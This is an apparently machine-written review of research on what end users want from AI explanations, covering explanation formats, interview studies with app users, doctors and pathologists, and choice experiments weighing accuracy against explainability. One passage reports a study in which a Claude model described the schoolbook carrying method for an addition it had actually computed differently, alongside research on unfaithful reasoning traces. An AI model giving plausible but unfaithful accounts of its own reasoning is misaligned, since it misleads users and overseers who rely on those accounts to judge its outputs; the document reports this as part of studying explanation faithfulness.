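# What end users want from AI explanations, and whether training data can provide it

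## Explanations, end users and the purposes explanations may serve

In explainable AI, an explanation is information for a person about why an AI system produced a particular output. Modern AI models produce outputs using millions or billions of numerical settings that nobody can read directly, and researchers have built many methods for making those outputs easier to understand. Most people who encounter an AI system had no part in building it. Whether they want explanations, what they would do with them and whether explanations help them are separate questions that often have different answers.

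Suppose a walker photographs a tall plant with white flower heads and asks an AI app what it is. The app answers "cow parsley". The walker has doubts, because poisonous hemlock looks much the same apart from the purple blotches on its stem. The app's makers could show several kinds of information alongside the answer.

A heatmap colours the parts of the photo that counted most towards the answer. It is the picture form of feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input mattered. If the colour sits on the flowers and the stem stays bare, the walker has learned something, though not why the flowers pointed to cow parsley. The app could instead show similar photos, often from the training data, the collection of cases from which the model learned. The walker can compare these example-based explanations with the plant by eye, but cannot tell which likeness the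 model picked up: the leaf, the light or the hedge behind. (Methods for training-data attribution go further and try to establish which training cases contributed to the output.)

A written justification gives reasons in ordinary words, such as "finely divided leaves, slightly hairy stem", and the walker can feel the stem to check. But a model can produce that sentence without having used the stem to reach its answer. Many current models also generate a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and the app could show a summary of it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers who use Claude models, states that programmers never receive the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and many Claude models return none by default. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning text from programmers. Someone reading a summary sees an outline of the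 steps but can't see what was left out.

A source is a document the user can open to check a claim, whether or not the model learned from it. A page in a field guide, for example, can help show whether the answer is true, but not how the model reached it. A confidence score of 85% gives the odds that the answer is right, provided that answers with that score are right about 85% of the time. It doesn't show where a mistake might lie. Strictly, neither a source nor a score is an explanation, since neither shows why the model gave its answer. We include them in the comparison because a walker who only wants to know whether to touch the plant may be better off with one of them. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, describes the usual sorting by format (visual, verbal or numerical). For this purpose,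 the difference between information about the model and information about the plant matters more than format.

### End users and developers

The walker is an end user, someone who uses an AI system but takes no part in building it. A developer builds, trains or debugs the model. A loan officer who uses a purchased model is therefore also an end user, even if they are an expert in lending. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) defines users more broadly, as everyone involved in a process that an AI system affects, which would include the loan applicant. It also observes that groups other than users, including developers, write nearly all of the literature on explanations.

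That imbalance shows in who the early methods served. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Some companies wanted to give customers reasons for decisions, such as those on insurance or loan applications. In practice, engineers and data scientists were by far the most common readers of explanations, which they used to check models before release. None of the eight deployments the paper lists served customers. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

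Explanations suit developers because a developer who learns that a model relies on a meaningless feature can drop the feature or collect more data, while an end user can do neither. Organisations also had reasons for keeping explanations away from end users. The explanations often disagreed with what domain experts believed, partly because models pick up correlations with no causal basis. Such explanations can help engineers find faults but are awkward to show customers. Finding the training cases that most influenced an output took too long to do on the spot, and some explanations risked exposing private data. Many organisations were also unclear about why they wanted explanations. Most of those that had deployed explanations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI, and the interviews predate today's chatbots, so the proportions may have changed since.

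As with older models, people in different roles want different information about large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024) reports interviews with people in many of these roles. Developers frequently asked for technical information, such as the confidence of a prediction. Every end user interviewed wanted to know who had created the model, and nobody in any other role raised that.

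Researchers have also been slow to test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a publication database, but could confirm a test with people in only 128 (0.7%). The true share is almost certainly higher, because their filter searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested its method with users, still a low share for a field that aims to make things understandable.

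### What an end user could do with an explanation

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of a bird-identification app, who described a range of purposes for explanations. Most of these also apply to the walker. An explanation could help the walker decide when to trust the app, perhaps believing it on sharp photos of common plants and doubting it on seedlings. It could also help the walker check a particular answer, or learn to identify the next plant without help. It could show how to give the app better input, for example by taking another photo if the stem was outside the frame. And if the heatmap highlights a fence post, the walker can report the error so that the developers can correct the system. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* adds the need to justify an action to somebody else, which matters more to a loan officer than to a walker.

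Each purpose requires something different from an explanation. A user who wants to learn botany needs the statement about hairy stems to be true of cow parsley, and it hardly matters whether the model used the stem. A user who wants to take a better photo or report a fault needs the explanation to be true of the model, because they will act on the model. A user deciding when to trust the model needs the explanation to look different when the answer is wrong. Even an accurate explanation doesn't help with this if it looks equally good beside right and wrong answers.

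Users can also help the system produce a better output, for example by retaking a photo, rather than trusting, checking or learning from the answer the app has already given. Kim and colleagues call this collaboration, and distinguish it from usability, which is using an output well. They illustrate collaboration with VizWiz, a system through which blind people sent photos to remote workers and asked questions about them. The photos often arrived blurred, tilted or badly framed, so the system's designers added prompts about lighting, centring and distance, which helped people take photos that the workers could use. The prompts did not explain anyone's reasoning, which suggests that some of what users hope to get from explanations is instructions. An experiment that fixes the AI's answers in advance therefore cannot measure any gain from better input.

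### Persuasive and faithful explanations

A justification can convince the walker and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains a simple example. Researchers followed the internal activity of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer was right and the explanation would serve as a lesson in addition, but it did not describe how the model had calculated the sum.

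A model does use the text of its reasoning trace, but readers are poor at seeing how, which limits traces as a way round this problem. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions about traces from two models solving school mathematics. Each question marked four earlier sentences and asked which one, if removed, would change a given later sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test is limited to the wording of a later sentence, which can change without affecting the final answer.

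In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reran small models many times from each point in a reasoning trace to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one trace, two self-checking remarks read almost alike, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Language models acting as judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score, so the text carries part of the information about which steps matter. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier test in which models that reason before answering were substantially more faithful than models that do not, though that test used only one kind of misleading hint. How to measure faithfulness remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*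 (2026) notes that existing measures rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

The danger for end users is misplaced trust. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) raises a similar concern about reasoning text, which can increase trust by appearing rational without justifying that trust. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and argues that the person receiving an explanation wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct. This is plainly true of developers but less clearly true of the walker, who may have no interest in the model and only want to be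 convinced when the answer is right and dissuaded when it is wrong.

### Four questions and the studies that answer them

Researchers study what end users say they want, what they choose when they have to give something up for it, what they do, and what improves their results.

Interviews and surveys record what people say. Interviews can reveal purposes that no researcher had thought of, and the reasons behind them, but twenty interviews cannot establish how common a wish is. A survey can measure that, though ticking "I would like to know this" takes almost no effort. The bird-app users were curious about nearly everything on the list, but many then said they would not go far out of their way to find out.

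Researchers can use choice experiments to estimate how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Respondents choose between, say, an app that explains its answers and another that is right more often, and researchers infer the trade-off from many such choices. The choices are usually hypothetical, and respondents may be judging a one-line description of an explanation they have never used.

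Records of behaviour show whether people open an explanation, how long they stay on it and whether they ask for more. They are the best evidence of demand in ordinary use, because reading takes time that people could spend on something else. However, they do not show why people open an explanation or ignore it. Someone who never opens it may trust the app, be in a hurry or have missed the button, and someone who does open it may learn nothing from it.

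Only controlled experiments can show that an explanation caused an improvement. Researchers randomly assign people to see an explanation or not, then compare the outcomes. They often measure reliance, trust calibration and joint performance. Reliance is acting on the AI's output, and overreliance is acting on it when it is wrong. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in the system matches how often it is right. Joint performance is how well the person and the AI do together, compared with the better of the two alone.

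A made-up example shows why the last comparison is demanding. Suppose the app names *A* plants out of 100 correctly, and the walker repairs *c* of its wrong answers but overturns *s* of its right ones. Together they score

$$J = A + c - s.$$

If the app gets 80 answers right and the walker corrects 10 errors but changes 12 right answers to wrong ones, the pair scores 78. A walker who would have scored 70 alone does eight points better with the app, but the pair still does worse than the app alone. An explanation that makes people accept more of the app's answers, right or wrong, reduces both corrections and spoiled answers. It improves the joint score only if it increases the number of corrections minus the number of spoiled answers, and the pair beats the app only if corrections outnumber spoiled answers.

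One weakness of many experiments is that they use a proxy task, in which participants look at an explanation and predict what the AI will decide, instead of making a decision with the AI's help as they would in practice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that participants doing a proxy task clearly preferred and trusted one style of explanation, but the difference in their performance was less pronounced. The paper concludes that preference may not predict performance, and that designers should use ratings of preference and trust alongside measures of performance. It also acknowledges that realistic experiments take a lot of time and money.

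Many tests fall well short of that standard. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, many recruited students in place of the pilots or doctors for whom the method was meant, some relied on two or three experts, and many just asked participants whether they found the system explainable or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) reviewed 58 studies of end users and grouped the effects of explanations under trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness. It had no separate heading for whether people made more correct decisions.

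## Interviews: what users of AI tools say they need

Kim and colleagues interviewed users of Merlin, an app with over a million downloads that takes a photo or sound recording and lists likely birds. Earlier interviews about explanations had mostly concerned prototypes or imagined systems for medical decisions, and the researchers wanted to hear from people who used a finished product in everyday life.

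They spoke to 20 people over Zoom in July and August 2022, for about an hour each. They recruited through a birdwatching chat server, a group for AI in conservation, their own institution and Twitter, where they wrote to accounts that had tweeted about Merlin. They chose volunteers with a wide mix of experience in AI and birdwatching. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, while five studied it or worked with it daily. Seven were beginners at birdwatching, and another seven had done it for years or worked with birds. All but one used the app at least once a week. The mix makes it possible to compare backgrounds, but it leaves out people who tried Merlin, distrusted it and deleted it, since all the participants liked the app enough to keep using it and to spend an hour talking about it.

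### Curiosity and effort

In each interview, the researchers first asked how the person used the app, then what they wanted to know about it. They gave participants a survey with ten categories of questions, on topics such as the training data, the app's accuracy, why it gave a particular answer, why it didn't give another one, and what would change its answer. For each question, participants could tick that they already knew the answer, were curious to know more, or both.

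Most or all participants ticked at least one of the two for every question. Kim and colleagues conclude that participants wanted to know everything about the app's AI. That slightly overstates the result, because someone who ticks "I know this" hasn't asked for anything. The interviewers also asked how much effort people would make to find out, and Kim and colleagues name ten of the 20 as saying they wouldn't go far out of their way. Several would read some documentation if it were easy to find. Three people who build AI systems were much keener, and talked about contacting the developers or experimenting with the data themselves. One user preferred not to know, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

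The paper's line between curious and incurious users is blurry. One keen birdwatcher is counted among both the ten who wouldn't go out of their way and the exceptions with unusually high curiosity. Another of the exceptions said they would never have thought to ask how the app judged a specific photo. Three more people grew curious as the interview went on, so some of the recorded curiosity probably came from the interviews themselves.

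### Who wanted what

Participants gave more practical answers once the conversation moved to using the app. The paper refers to participants by number, so readers can count how many it names for each wish.

| What participants wanted | Participants named, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| *Before seeing any explanations* | |
| A display of the app's confidence | 8 |
| A general sense of what the app can and can't do | 6 |
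| More detailed answers, to make checking easier | 4 |
| *After seeing mock-ups of explanations* | |
| To learn to identify birds themselves | 14 |
| To decide when to trust the app | 7 |
| To give the app better photos or recordings | 4 |
| To give the developers useful feedback | 3 |

These are minimum counts, since the paper may name only the clearest cases and people may share purposes they didn't mention. Even so, twice as many Merlin users wanted to learn from explanations as wanted help deciding when to trust the AI, which is the reason researchers usually give for providing them. One user pointed out that beginners normally learn from experienced birdwatchers, but not everyone knows one.

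Kim and colleagues suspect that participants wanted to learn from Merlin because it is better at its task than most of them are. A person who unlocks a phone with their face has nothing to learn from the phone about recognising faces. So the result may carry over to apps for plants or skin conditions but not to many others. Participants also knew that the app might use different features from those experts use, but this didn't worry them much. Perhaps it should have, because learning a feature that works only on the app's photos means learning something false about birds.

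The paper's main claim is that all 20 participants wanted information that would improve their collaboration with the AI, but the section that makes this claim names only 15 of them. More importantly, most of what those 15 asked for was help in using the app's answers, which the paper classes as usability, not collaboration. Eight wanted to see the app's confidence. Others wanted it to mark which part of a recording contained which bird, or to specify the type of call it had detected, so that they could check its answers. The paper names only seven participants who wanted to use explanations to help the app, by giving it better inputs or giving its developers feedback.

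The researchers describe collaboration as a theme they interpreted from what people said. One of them applied the final list of themes to all 20 transcripts. They chose not to measure whether independent readers would have sorted the material the same way, because they considered such a measure poorly suited to interpretive research. This is a reasonable way to discover a theme but a poor basis for the word "unanimously", which is a claim about numbers. The interviews support the claim that most of these users wanted practical help with the app's answers and that a smaller group also wanted to help the app.

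Some of the best evidence for that smaller group comes from what people had already done. One user avoided blurry photos, looked for side-on shots and raised the contrast before uploading. Four had played Merlin the sounds of other animals or their own bird impressions to find out when it failed, and two had cut recordings or removed the location to see whether the answer changed. These are still people's own accounts, but people are less likely to invent a habit on the spot than an intention. These habits also weaken the case for explanations, because people had formed them without any.

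### Reactions to four kinds of explanation

Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they drew mock-up explanations for three real identifications. One identification was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birdwatcher could make (a marsh wren taken for a house wren), and one was a mistake that no person would make. Participants saw four kinds of explanation in random order and knew they were invented.

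Participants disagreed most about heatmaps. Some found them attractive and immediately clear, and a few could see from them how the app had gone wrong. On the wren photo, for example, the colour missed the white eyebrow that separates the two species. But ten participants found the heatmaps too coarse, often because the colour just covered the bird. Others complained that a heatmap doesn't explain why a region mattered, or that it wouldn't lead them to take a different photo next time.

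The second kind showed training photos of the named bird, with a caption identifying them as the ones the model rated most similar to the user's photo. Everyone found this easy to understand. Four people thought it would help them decide when to trust the app, because they could compare the photos themselves. Eight, including one of those four, found it uninformative. They couldn't tell which features the model had matched, and Merlin already shows example photos beside each answer. Two preferred those existing photos, which are better and more carefully chosen. An expert birdwatcher doubted that the examples would help beginners with difficult species, where the differences are too subtle for them to see.

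The caption's wording affects what we can conclude from this result about training data. The researchers meant the mock-up to stand for methods that find the training examples important to an output, but the caption mentioned only similarity, so participants were judging a set of lookalikes. The photos also all showed the species the app had named. When the app mistakes a marsh wren for a house wren, this kind of display shows house wrens that look like the user's bird. To someone who doesn't know about the eyebrow, it would look much like the display for a correct answer.

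A third mock-up listed features in words, such as "long beak" and "black feathers", with a number for how strongly each counted for or against the answer. Most participants liked it because birdwatchers identify birds this way and because they could disagree with a single item. One participant would reject the answer if the list included red feathers and the photo showed none. But the words were too general for participants who use terms such as "wingbar" and "rump". Seven wanted the numbers to be easier to understand, and one asked whether 1.7 was good.

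The favourite, picked by 14 participants, used what researchers call prototypes. It drew boxes around parts of the user's photo and matched each one to part of a photo the model was trained on. Participants liked it because it was visual, specific and close to how birdwatchers teach each other. They complained mostly about clutter on the screen and boxes around the feet, which rarely distinguish one species from another.

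Prototypes and the unpopular example photos both come from the training data, but prototypes point to the wing or the head, so the user has much less to compare. The Merlin interviews therefore suggest that whole, unmarked training photos leave too much of the work to the user. They give no reason to think that users reject training data as such.

The 14 votes were for a format. Because the researchers drew the explanations by hand, the study couldn't test whether a prototype display would have exposed a real fault in Merlin. People also favoured formats that resemble human reasoning, which are plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the prototypes with experts and users and leaving out dull ones such as feet. That would make the display better for teaching birdwatching, but if a model relies on feet, the edited display would hide this from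 the people who most need to know.

A few participants anticipated these problems. One who knew the research said that example photos felt like "cheating interpretability" unless the app really worked by grouping similar pictures. Two others worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would lead beginners to learn the wrong bird or cling to the mistake.

### Laypeople with more at stake

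Merlin's users risk little if the app is wrong. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, asked 32 people to imagine situations that mattered more: setting the price of their house, learning their risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for an important biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. They recruited participants in and around Vancouver in 2019 through online notices and posters in libraries and community centres. Participants were between 19 and 73 years old and had no technical training in AI. That makes them a more ordinary group than the Merlin users, but they were reacting to storyboards of systems they had never used.

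In the interviews, the researchers first described a situation and asked participants whether they would want an explanation and, if so, what kind. They then showed them cards with twelve forms of information, and participants chose, ranked and combined the ones they found useful. Eight of the forms were explanations based on features, examples or rules. The other four gave background: the input, the output with its certainty, the model's overall accuracy and a summary of its training data.

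Whether people wanted an explanation depended heavily on whether they agreed with the AI. When its answer matched their expectations, some didn't want one, and one person said she wouldn't waste her time on explanations. A few still wanted reasons, either to feel more confident (a seller could use them to defend the price of a house) or to learn how to improve the result. When the AI contradicted them, most wanted to know why. Some who were sure of their own judgement lost trust in the AI and had no interest in looking further, and others would have gone to a human expert.

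This pattern makes sense as a way to save effort, but people who check only when they disagree with the AI will never catch a mistake they share with it. They also wouldn't read explanations offered on request in those cases.

For many participants, a good track record could replace an explanation. One said he couldn't judge a medical argument even if the AI gave him one, so the accuracy figure would be enough. Others wanted to test the system themselves, particularly the car, or relied on government approval and the company's reputation. None of this explains why the model produced an output.

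Feature attribution did well among the explanations proper. Participants chose it 143 times out of 248, and everyone understood the bar charts and coloured images at once. But participants also misused them. One saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in the diabetes prediction, and planned to change her diet and not bother going to the gym every day. The chart only showed what the model had used, and a feature can predict diabetes without causing it. Very few participants asked for evidence that acting on a feature would change their health. An explanation that is faithful to the model and easy to read can still lead to a bad decision if the reader takes it for a fact about the world.

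Participants had less expected problems with other cards. Some thought the rules summarising the model's behaviour were instructions written by programmers. Only a few could read the chart showing how two features worked together. The card about training data showed how outcomes were distributed across the dataset, and some participants misunderstood it even after the researchers had explained it. Those who understood it mostly concluded that more data meant more experience and therefore more trust. But one woman, who knew that many medical studies had neglected women, wanted to know whether the data covered people like her. Showing her individual training cases would not have answered this question, because it was about the dataset as a whole.

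Participants again found similar examples easy to grasp. In the diabetes task, one participant said that the record of a comparable person who had developed the disease made her trust the prediction "on an emotional level", whereas the accuracy figure had appealed only to her reason. This is a reason to show such examples but also to be careful with them, because one vivid case is weak evidence and would be just as moving if the prediction were wrong.

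The examples here, unlike those in the Merlin mock-up, could come with different answers, so a user might see a photo of one bird next to similar photos of several other species. Some participants found this confusing and complained of too many choices. But the disagreement is useful because it shows that the case is close. One participant said that finding his own answer among the examples would help him judge whether the AI was hopeless or only slightly off. Removing the conflicting examples produces a display that more people like, but it gives users less warning of a mistake.

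After sorting the cards, participants judged that their chosen combination met the need in 231 of 279 cases (83%). A high score was likely, because they had just put the combinations together themselves. A later version of the paper, *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023), bases a new measure of explanation methods, called verifiability, on one of the participants' wishes. They wanted to check the AI by comparing its important features with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject well, but for someone with mistaken beliefs it would favour an AI whose important features match those beliefs.

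### Users of chatbots and self-driving cars

Interviews with chatbot users provide less evidence. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to interview people about their experience with a chatbot. The interviewer offered no list of features to choose from, so any mention of explanations came from the users. Some praised the openness of the AI's reasoning, and the researchers think these people had probably used DeepSeek-R1, which displays its reasoning trace. Some users explicitly asked to see the model's thinking, while others wanted the display to be optional. Users also complained that chatbots were too wordy, which is a reason not to show a long trace above every answer.

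*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) examines risks that chatbot users had reported of their own accord, only 1.23% of which concerned explanations or understanding the output. The figure is low partly because people can want an explanation without regarding its absence as a risk. In their comments, users tended to care about the reasons for an answer when the stakes were high and they needed to verify it. Otherwise, they tended to see detail as getting in the way. One guessed that the average user wants a summary and not "the entire thinking logic". The Vancouver participants said something similar about predictions they already agreed with.

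In a self-driving car, the AI acts before passengers can accept or reject its decision. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) found that people wanted explanations to understand the situation on the road and to satisfy a wider curiosity about AI. They also wanted to contest behaviour they disliked and to have a way to repair trust afterwards. Contesting hardly comes up in the Merlin interviews, where users who disagree with the app can just ignore it.

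### Professionals who have to answer for a decision

People who use AI at work often have to defend the result to others. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *The AI-DEC*, gave design cards to 16 people in healthcare, finance and management who used AI systems every day. The workers picked their five most important kinds of question and then built explanations to answer them, choosing the content, the format, the timing and whether they could reply. Their designs varied with the AI's role in their workplace and with how much they valued their own autonomy, so two people using the same software could reasonably want different explanations.

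Researchers have often interviewed doctors, and the need to justify decisions is clearest among them. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care doctors imagined an alarm warning that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest when they had suspected nothing. The emergency doctors imagined a patient who seemed generally well but whom the system had ranked as high-risk. In both scenarios the doctor and the AI disagree, and the Vancouver interviews suggest that this is when people most want explanations. Most of the doctors also knew clinical machine learning well, and some took part in research on it. For both reasons, the study probably overstates how much explanation an average doctor would ask for on an average day.

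The clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. For that they needed to know which features had led to the prediction and whether those features made medical sense. They would accept an imperfect model if they understood its limitations, for example that it lacked part of a patient's history. They also regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. They suggested that the system should issue alerts only when its certainty was very high, since hospital staff already get more alarms than they can attend to. Whether they kept using a tool would depend on whether its predictions continued to be right for their own patients.

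Tonekaboni and colleagues also asked about similar past patients, the medical counterpart of Merlin's example photos. The doctors thought these cases could help with diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where there is no time to read other patients' records. They also doubted that "similar" had one meaning, because two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. Some wanted to see similar patients because they were curious which treatments those patients had received and how they had fared. This is a medical question, so a good search of the hospital's records could answer it, whether or not the model had learned from those patients.

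The doctors in Toronto mostly discussed single predictions, but pathologists also wanted to know about the system as a whole. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the system was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and whether it had a medical point of view, such as a tendency to grade cancers severely. They compared this to knowing a colleague they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague is cautious can interpret the opinion without hearing the full reasoning each time.

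*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021), by much of the same team, followed up on whether the things people asked for in the earlier interviews turned out to be useful, which interviewers rarely do. The team used those interviews to write an introduction to the cancer-grading assistant and gave it to 20 pathologists, who then reviewed biopsies over eight weeks, both with and without the AI. Seventeen of them reported afterwards on what had helped.

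Pathologists had asked about the model's strengths and weaknesses, but when the team gave them standard accuracy measures, they couldn't tell how to use the numbers in their work, partly because they didn't know how their own error rates compared. So the team rewrote the information as advice. General pathologists tend to overrate the mildest grade of prostate cancer, grade group 1, as group 2, and the AI was better at telling the two apart. The introduction therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the AI's answer carefully if it chose group 1. Participants named this advice as the most useful thing in the materials, though it didn't explain how the AI reached its grade.

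Many also valued knowing that specialists in urological pathology, not general pathologists, had labelled the data the team used to test the model. One said they might otherwise have ignored the AI and kept to their first impression. The 2019 interviewees had also wanted to know which doctors had labelled the training data. For these users, a sentence about who had labelled the data provided some of what researchers often expect from explanations, without anyone having to trace individual predictions.

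When the team asked the 17 pathologists what they remembered, nine mentioned the advice about the two grades. With the AI's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the figures were 71% and 69%. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and do not claim that the advice caused the difference. The pathologists who remembered it may have paid more attention to the AI throughout.

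## Surveys and choice experiments: how much people value an explanation

Most surveys, like interviews, let people ask for an explanation without giving anything up, so their answers don't show whether they would accept more mistakes, wait longer or pay extra to get one. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked about the same kinds of system first without a trade-off and then with one.

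### Ratings and a slider

The seven studies had 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In most of them, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that people could understand how an AI reached its decisions, even if it performed accurately. The uses ranged from organising photos to reviewing parole. Samples resembling the American and British populations gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68, well above the midpoint of 3, which was labelled "moderately important". The first study, with 170 people, found a median rating of 5 for parole and 2 for photos. Ratings did not clearly differ between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised somebody.

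Another 84 people rated different versions of the same cases. Higher stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity (such as a vaccine shortage) raised it by 0.49. A further 261 people rated the importance of explanations from systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Their ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose but never averaged below 3.72. Judging by ratings alone, people want explanations even from the more accurate systems.

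Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to trade explainability against accuracy. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Among 1,344 Americans, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint towards accuracy, and a study with 112 people found a similar result. High stakes and scarcity now pushed people towards accuracy, although these effects were tiny in the larger study.

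So the conditions that made people rate explanations as more important also made them more willing to give explanations up. Nussberger and colleagues call these attitudes capricious, but a simpler reading is that people care more about every aspect of a decision when the decision matters more. Someone hoping for one of the last vaccines wants both the right decision and the reasons for it, and on a rating scale they can mark both as important without having to choose between them.

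The slider shows which way people lean but not much about how strongly. Nobody has a use for an AI that is "not at all accurate", however well it explains itself, so a lean towards accuracy was close to guaranteed, but it was surprisingly mild. The slider also doesn't measure how much accuracy someone would give up for an explanation.

### Choosing between three systems

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people, most of them in Britain, to choose between a fully transparent system that was right in 75 cases out of 100, a partly transparent one that was right in 85, and an opaque one that was right in 95. Each participant chose a system for one of four purposes: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation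 programme.

Judging by the average and spread of the choices, about a third of participants picked each system, so about a third gave up 20 percentage points of accuracy for full transparency. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were nearly twice as high for the eye disease as for hiring or credit. But the purpose, the wording and whether participants had to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the variation. People inclined to trust automated systems leaned towards accuracy, while those who enjoy exploring how technology works leaned towards transparency.

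These participants were choosing for an organisation that would use the system, such as a hospital or an employer. An employer may want transparency to defend its decisions, but an applicant would want it for a different reason.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much longer to think. They organised two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members of the public selected to resemble the population of England. Over five days, the jurors questioned expert witnesses and discussed four scenarios. They then voted anonymously for one of three systems in each.

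| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, the jurors almost unanimously favored accuracy. One group compared receiving a matching kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A juror pointed out that most stroke patients don't ask how the doctors made the diagnosis. Outside health care, jurors thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help humans find and correct bias.

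This split seems to depend more on what the affected person could do with an explanation than on the stakes, which are high in criminal justice too. A rejected applicant can write a better application or challenge the decision, but a patient with a well-matched kidney has nothing to challenge. It may also matter that people can eventually see whether a transplant worked, whereas nobody finds out how the rejected applicant would have done in the job.

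The 36 jurors had spent a week talking to each other, so their votes are far from independent. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors divided equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Even so, the health-care result is much more lopsided than Hunsicker and colleagues' result. Their statistical model implies that only about 36% to 50% of people choosing for the eye disease took the most accurate system, depending on how the task was worded. The jurors had heard evidence and had time to consider what a missed stroke means for the patient. They also knew that the fully explained system was worse than a human expert, while the online participants read that all three systems were already in use elsewhere.

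### How a conjoint experiment works

With the slider and the three systems, more explanation always came with less accuracy, so researchers can't tell how much each counted separately or compare them with anything else people care about. Researchers can do both with a conjoint experiment. They describe each system by several attributes, such as how well it performs and who is responsible for its decisions, and give each attribute two or more levels. They vary the levels independently, so an explainable system is sometimes more accurate than the alternative and sometimes less. Each respondent then makes a series of choices between systems. If people keep picking explainable systems whatever the other attributes are, explanation must matter a lot to them.

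The analysis gives every level a score, called a part-worth, and adds up the scores of a system's levels to get its total appeal *U*. In the standard model, the chance that someone picks system *j* from the set on offer is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}.$$

The importance of an attribute is the gap between its best and worst levels, as a percentage of the sum of all the attributes' gaps. Respondents never directly state how much they care about anything, which leaves less room for answers that merely sound good. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* makes this point and uses the method to weigh price and waiting time, but explanation wasn't one of its attributes. In the experiments below, respondents have to give up accuracy, rather than money or time, to get an explanation.

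*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a conjoint survey of 1,027 Danish adults. Respondents imagined that a hospital would use AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. They then chose one of three systems, or none, twelve times. Whether a doctor had final responsibility carried 46.8% of the weight in their choices. Explanation came second with 27.3%, followed by whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination (14.8%). Performance carried only 6.6%.

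Measured in part-worths, moving from no explanation to a decision as explainable as a doctor's added 1.94 to a system's appeal, while moving from a doctor's level of performance to a significantly better one added 0.59. If one system matched a doctor on both explainability and performance, and an otherwise identical system performed significantly better but gave no explanation, the first would lead by about 1.36. A respondent with these average part-worths would choose it roughly 80% of the time.

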